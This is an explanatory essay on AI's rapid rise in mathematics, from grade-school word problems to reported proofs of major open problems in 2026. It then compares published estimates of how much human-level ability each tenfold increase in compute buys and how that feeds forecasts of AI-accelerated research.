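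### Mathematics, from fourth grade to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the field in which a single kind of AI system has risen through the most levels of human ability. The first two rows of the table come from Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

| Date | What AI achieved |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 55% on a test of simple word problems, where children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% |
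| 2023 | 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admission test |
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| May 2026 | Disproof of a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 |
| September 2026 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

AI took more than half a century of research to reach the level of a ten-year-old, and five years later it was proving theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. That pattern resembles Yudkowsky's drawing much more than the history of chess does, though the change took five years rather than the single day Alexander once imagined.

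The last stretch especially surprised specialists. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt gave a reason to expect a long wait after success in contests, which is that contest problems can be solved with a limited set of known techniques, while research problems often cannot. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 16 months after the Olympiad gold medal.

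Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems with known answers, show the upper part of this climb in more detail. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Todd reports that they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, partly because he hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

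Progress looks more even when measured in odds rather than percentages. The odds of a correct answer rose at least 33-fold in the first 13 months and another 24-fold in the next nine, so progress was fairly steady with some acceleration. The FrontierMath results show that AI crossed the part of the human range near the top in less than two years. They do not show how long it took to cross the whole range, because an ordinary person would solve almost none of these problems.

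### Open problems

Unsolved problems have no answer key and no human score, but we can compare how many get solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) sees no precedent in the history of science for the wave of solutions that AIs and people relying heavily on AI produced within a few months of 2026. The closest parallel may be what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo.

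The largest batch came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published solutions to 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that these included 90 from a list of the top 500 open problems. Even outstanding mathematicians usually solve only a handful of well-known problems in a career. But OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it solved only about 9% of them. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish which problems the model failed to solve. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the failures have a common cause, such as weakness in one branch of mathematics.

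On some problems, the best human mathematicians may not be far behind AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes how Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. Hours later, a colleague announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, but if it is correct, one person reached the same result at about the same time.

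### One agent or ten thousand?

Unlike a human mathematician, AI can be copied, so it can now get results from the number of agents as well as from their talent. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a total of 880,000 hours, which would have taken a single agent about a century of uninterrupted work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Millennium problems. The Navier–Stokes result shows that a large organisation of AI agents can outdo the mathematical profession on a particular problem, but it is weaker evidence that one agent is a better mathematician than any person.

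The October results are better evidence for that. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that nearly every paper came from one agent responding to one prompt, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. An earlier model solved ten open problems for only about $2,000 of computation in total, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

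The dates of such results also depend on when someone tries the problem with a model. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that after OpenAI's unreleased model disproved the Erdős conjecture in May, a mathematician got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, but existing models could probably do more than anyone had tried. Some of the sudden progress in 2026 may therefore reflect more attempts, and AI may have reached the level of the best mathematicians more gradually than the headlines suggest.

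### Uneven abilities

An AI can be far ahead of people at a task and still fail at parts of it that people can manage. About a decade after Rybka passed the highest human rating, the best chess programs still could not handle some endgame positions that people could solve, according to another reader of *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Language models have had similar gaps. Around the time one of them scored 700 on the SAT's mathematics section, AI tools were notoriously bad at counting the r's in "strawberry", as Mint reports.

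The gaps between subjects could be even wider. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Such a system would be hard to place on Yudkowsky's line, where an AI passes the village idiot before it passes Einstein.

People who learn advanced mathematics easily can usually learn other difficult subjects. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that we can assume the same of AI, whose gains have been fastest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the results. He suspects that clever people have better brain hardware, which helps with everything, rather than a few general tricks that an AI could learn from mathematics. AI's progress in forecasting is some evidence that its gains extend beyond such easily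 checked fields, since nobody can check a forecast until the event has happened.

### Faster in years, but perhaps not in compute

In recent years, AI has gone from ordinary to the best human performance faster on some tasks than it did in chess or Go. It is less clear whether the change now requires less computation. If the computers available to chess programmers doubled in speed every two years, they became about 24 million times as fast between 1957 and 2006. Better programs increased effective compute further.

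The model that nearly matched the children in mathematics in 2021 was a version of GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. If training the models behind the 2026 results took 10²⁶ operations and methods became six times as efficient each year, effective compute grew about 2.6 million-fold in five years. If training took 10²⁷ operations, the growth was 26 million-fold, close to the figure for chess.

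The comparison is crude because the developers haven't published the training figures, estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely, and chess programs did most of their computing during the game, while language models do much of theirs in training. Still, the figures suggest that going from a child's mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis may have required roughly as large a multiplication of compute as going from a chess beginner to the world champion. AI crossed the mathematical range in about a tenth of the time because effective compute was growing much faster. AI can therefore cross a range of human ability in only a few years even when doing so takes orders of magnitude more compute, but a slowdown in chips or methods would make the next range take longer.

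## How have brain and talent comparisons been turned into AI forecasts?

AI crossed the human range in mathematics within about five years, helped by very fast growth in effective compute. To predict the effect of the next tenfold increase, forecasters need to know how much ability additional compute produces. They have tried to estimate this from animal brains, exam results, IQ questions and the differences between good and excellent researchers.

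### Brains as trained networks

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed in 2022 that the ability of both brains and artificial networks is proportional to the total computation used to train them. For a brain, he multiplied the number of synapses by about 100 operations a second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A raven's 2 trillion synapses perform 2 × 10²² operations in about three years. A person has about a hundred times as many synapses and, by Cannell's count, trains them until age 30, which gives roughly 10²⁵ operations.

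| Brain or network | Operations in training |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, which sorts photographs | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, which plays the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell thought this order roughly matched how capable the systems are, though he placed VPT between a cat and a raven. He extrapolated the growth in training computation to predict that AI would match humans between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AI with general human ability by 2032.

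The list supports the ranking much better than the claim of proportionality. Taken literally, the claim implies that a person is 500 times as able as a raven and 100 million times as able as a honeybee, but nobody has measured either ratio. By at least one measure, language models improve far less than proportionally with training computation. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss and reports that it grows as the 1/20th power of training computation. At that rate, a 100-million-fold increase in computation would raise accuracy only 2.5-fold.

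Cannell's date doesn't depend on proportionality, since he needs only the point at which networks match people. That point depends on how he counts a brain's operations. A synapse can operate about 100 times a second, but on average it receives about one signal a second. Cannell used the higher rate because artificial networks calculate whether or not there is a signal. At the lower rate, a human brain would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations by the age of 30, and GPT-3 would have passed that total in 2020.

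His threshold has held up fairly well. GPT-4 probably passed 10²⁵ operations in 2023 without matching people in general, but he allowed for an error of about a factor of ten. According to Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, and by then AI was surpassing people at a lot of intellectual work.

Other forecasts based on the brain have varied widely. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. The paper still considers this method's record surprisingly good compared with other predictions made at the time.

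### From exam scores to standard deviations

In the Redwood Research analysis, Ryan Greenblatt imagines 20 million copies of an AI, each running at 200 times human speed. He estimated in June 2025 that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises each copy's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. He assumed that the same increase would also allow three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast.

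Greenblatt's main evidence comes from exams with a known spread of human scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.2 on a law school admission test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. On an exam for postgraduate study, it gained 1.0 SD in the quantitative part and 1.4 in the verbal part. These gains average 1.2 SD. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, which implies a gain of about 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase.

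OpenAI's reasoning models gave a similar result. Scores in programming and mathematics contests rose by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1, and by about 1 SD again from o1 to o3. Greenblatt thought each step took roughly ten times as much effective compute in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was only part of the models' training, so their total compute may have grown by less.

Go suggests higher returns. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SD for nearly three times the computation, or about 4 SD for ten times. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. The final version also used a larger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same levels. He takes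 2 to 4 SD as the range.

He also used the correlation between brain volume and IQ. If one SD of brain volume is 12%, a brain ten times as large is about 20 SD larger, because 1.12^20 is roughly 10. At 0.3 SD of IQ per SD of volume, that gives a gain of 6 SD in IQ.

This estimate assumes that computation grows in proportion to brain size. When AI developers enlarge a model, they usually increase its training data by the same factor, so ten times the computation makes the model only about 3.2 times as large. With that scaling, the estimate falls to 3 standard deviations.

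The brain estimate is the least well supported, because it extends the correlation far beyond the size of any real brain and assumes that volume causes the entire correlation. Greenblatt notes that people with fewer harmful mutations might have brains that are both larger and better for other reasons. Replacing the correlation of 0.3 with the 0.18 found among siblings lowers the two results to 3.7 and 1.8 SD. He gave the brain comparison little weight, though it raised his estimate somewhat.

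### What lies beyond the best human?

Greenblatt also considered measuring ability by rank. On this measure, ten times the effective compute improves an AI's rank in a profession 20-fold, for example from 2,000th to 100th. An AI that already ranks first can still improve, to the level of the best person across ten Earths, then across a hundred.

The two measures agree at first. Moving from 1.5 to 2.7 SD above the median takes someone from the top 1 in 15 to the top 1 in 290, about a 20-fold improvement in rank. Further out, each SD improves rank by a much larger factor, because a bell curve thins out faster and faster. Going from 4 to 5 SD improves rank 110-fold, and going from 6 to 7 SD about 770-fold.

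Greenblatt's central case is a million-fold increase in effective compute in the year after AI takes over AI research, starting with AI slightly below the best human researchers. In a profession of 2 million people, the best is about 5 SD above the median. Adding 1.2 SD for each of the six tenfold increases brings the AI to roughly 11 SD, which the best person would reach on only one in about 10²¹ Earths. Extrapolating by rank instead would make AI researchers only as good as the best person across about ten million Earths. Because the human brain has limits, adding more Earths would stop producing better people long before 10²¹, so the comparison can only suggest how far beyond us such an AI might be.

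He prefers SDs to rank for AI beyond the human range because of Go. He expects that developers could now make a program that would beat the best player from a billion Earths, and a 20-fold gain in rank seems too slow to explain that. But he thinks rank may be more accurate near the top of the human range, since AI has often crossed that part more slowly than the SD estimate predicts.

Greenblatt checked the result without using effective compute. He assumed AI would take two years to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best researchers, a gap of about 3 SD. Five years of progress at that rate would add 7.5 SD, close to the 7.2 SD from his main method. But nobody can measure the actual time until AI has crossed the gap.

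### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

The LessWrong post described in the first section, which treats intelligence as the logarithm of compute, estimates that ten times the effective compute adds 50 IQ points (3.3 SD), with a range of 25 to 100. The estimate compares how much IQ and how much compute it takes to raise a success rate from 10% to 90%. People answering a question usually need 25 to 70 more IQ points, and AI on a benchmark usually needs 0.5 to 2 orders of magnitude more compute. Dividing the extremes of the first range by those of the second gives about 12 to 140 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, a wider range than the post states.

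The weakest step is treating a benchmark like a single question. Designers mix easy and hard tasks so that models take longer to master the whole test. AI may need a much smaller increase in compute to go from failing to solving any one task, which would make the gain in IQ larger.

Researchers could avoid this problem by giving people and AI models the same questions. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project does something close to this with a test kept offline so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. Scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, the gain was 1.0 to 1.3 SD per factor of ten. The post treats this as a lower bound because weaknesses in a few kinds of question can lower a model's total score.

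The post estimates that reaching IQ 1000 would take 18 orders of magnitude of improvement. Perhaps five could come from better processors before they reach a physical limit on heat, and perhaps five from better algorithms. More electricity could supply only a couple of the remaining eight without enormous economic growth. The post therefore predicts AI with an IQ of about 300 to 500 in the early 2030s, to the extent that such scores mean anything. Its range of 25 to 100 IQ points per order of magnitude implies that IQ 1000 could require between 9 and 36 orders of magnitude.

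Readers had several objections besides benchmark design. One was that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem much closer to them in ability than the estimate implies. By the estimate, a model with half the parameters and half the data takes a quarter of the computation to train and should score 30 points lower. On the offline test, Claude Opus 5 scored 130 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 113, a gap of 17 points, although neither model's size is public. The author replied that imitation gives a small model more information per example, so its own training computation is a poor guide to its ability.

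Another reader objected that loss follows a power law in data rather than a logarithm. The author answered that success on a particular task can still follow an S-curve. Both can be right, because loss and success rate are different measures.

The estimate also implies a 60-fold difference in effective compute between people 3 SD below average and people 3 SD above, a gap of 90 IQ points. Brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so the post suggests that some people learn more efficiently or use a larger share of their neurons for abstract reasoning.

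### The estimates side by side

Cannell's model gives a ratio of abilities instead of a number of SDs. For a rough conversion, suppose that one SD of ability multiplies output by 1.6, as it did for citations per paper in the study of physicists. Ten times the output then corresponds to about 5 SD of ability.

| Basis of the estimate | SD of human ability per tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | 0.8 to 1.2 |
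| Reasoning models in contests | about 1 |
| IQ tests taken by AI models | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 |
| Brain volume, with data also growing | 3 |
| IQ questions compared with benchmarks | 3.3 (1.7 to 6.7) |
| Cannell's proportionality, converted | about 5 |
| Brain volume alone | 6 |

An average member of a large profession is about 5 standard deviations (SD) below the best. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and each tenfold increase adds 1.2 SD of ability, AI would cross that gap in about four years. At 3.3 SD per tenfold increase it would take 18 months, and at 6 SD it would take ten months.

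The estimates that compare AI models directly with people mostly fall near 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute. Chess gives a similar figure, since computers became about 24 million times as fast while programs rose from beginner level to above the best human. If that range spans about 7 SD, each tenfold increase in speed brought slightly less than 1 SD. Counting better programs as extra compute would lower the figure. The higher estimates depend on a single Go run, on brains far outside the human range, or on comparing different kinds of test.

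### From skill to research speed

Forecasts of how AI will speed up its own development also need to convert skill into results. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone there were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, accounted for a factor of 3.25.

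They estimated that AI researchers as good as the best human, but 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the company's staff, would speed up progress in AI software 25-fold. Waiting for experiments prevents a much larger gain. Their next milestone is an AI researcher that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. They measure that gap on a logarithmic scale as a factor of 3.25, so doubling it multiplies the speed-up by 3.25 twice, or about 10, from 25-fold to 250-fold.

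The forecast also depends on how much research separates these milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of total research multiplies the AI's skill by a fixed factor. Suppose people needed ten years of work to build an AI as good as the median researcher and would need five more to match the best. Total work would then grow from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Two more gaps of the same size would multiply it by 1.5² = 2.25, to almost 34 years, so people would need 19 more. With AI doing the research 25 to 250 times as fast, that work would take about four months.

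Almost every number in this calculation is a guess, and the 19-year estimate ranges from 2.3 to 380 years. But the spread of talent matters so much because if AI chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable, progress is ten times as fast, even if no experiment finishes sooner.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* from the same group puts this idea into equations. By default, someone 3.1 SD above the median researcher has 3.7 times as much taste, and every further 3.1 SD multiplies taste by 3.7 again. An AI's position in SDs rises with the logarithm of effective compute. With a fixed supply of computation and no further gains from coding, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to

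S^(m − β)

Here m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If m is larger than β, each improvement comes sooner than the last. With the median settings, m is about 0.25 and β about 0.32, so each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings become faster.

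The forecast is very sensitive to the estimate of how much better the best researchers are, which is based on a few people's guesses about their colleagues. Because m is proportional to the logarithm of this estimate, raising it from 3.7 to 5.3, with everything else unchanged, would make m equal to β. Any further increase would change the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion, with progress accelerating through better taste alone.

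In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) convert higher ability into an equivalent number of extra workers. They define r as the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. Data on image-recognition programs suggest an r of 1.4 for efficiency alone. Based partly on studies of human productivity, Davidson and Houlden double this estimate because better software also makes AI more capable. After several other adjustments, they arrive at 1.2. If they had not doubled the estimate, the same adjustments would have given about 0.6, which implies that progress would slow down.

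They put the chance that AI makes more than three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at 20%. Their forecast is not independent evidence for the others, because they use the surveys by Kokotajlo and Lifland to help estimate the initial speed-up and Greenblatt's conversion to describe the resulting AI.

### Does the advantage keep multiplying?

All these forecasts extrapolate from differences among people to minds well beyond the best person, so they depend on the shape of the talent distribution. If equal steps in skill multiply output, as in Shockley's model of research, and one step of 3.1 SD above the median multiplies taste by 3.7, then three steps give 3.7³, or 51 times the median researcher's taste. If each step instead adds the same amount as the first, three steps give only 9.1 times the median. Under the additive assumption, each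 further SD would improve taste by a smaller percentage than the last, and gains in taste alone could not keep research accelerating.

A survey of twelve people supports multiplicative scaling within the human range. Their answers implied that each standard deviation multiplies research taste by about the same factor between the median and the top researchers as between the 90th percentile and the top. Nobody can check whether the pattern continues at 9 standard deviations, because no humans are at that level.

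Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that the trend probably continues for some distance, because output among researchers looks heavy-tailed and shows no sign of levelling off at the top. They speculate that with a thousand or a million Earths, the best researcher might have ten times as much taste as today's best. Under the later model's default settings, in a profession of 2 million people per Earth, the best person on a million Earths would be about 2.2 SD better than the best on one and would have only 2.6 times as much taste, so a tenfold advantage would need a heavier tail.

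They also cite researchers' pay as evidence. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* puts yearly compensation at around $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers and over $30 million for the most sought-after people, but calls vastly superior skill the "naive explanation" for the gap. A researcher who directs a billion dollars' worth of computation and uses it 5% better than a rival adds $50 million of value, so very high pay can reflect a small advantage in skill applied to a large budget.

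The forecasts also depend on AI acquiring research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat taste as a separate skill, and acknowledges that superhuman taste could make later progress faster than it predicts. In a 2026 test, models tried to predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Human experts were right 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 did slightly better than chance, and no other leading model clearly beat chance. The test covers one field and measures agreement with experts rather than the success of the research, but it suggests that the models' taste lagged well behind their coding and mathematical abilities.
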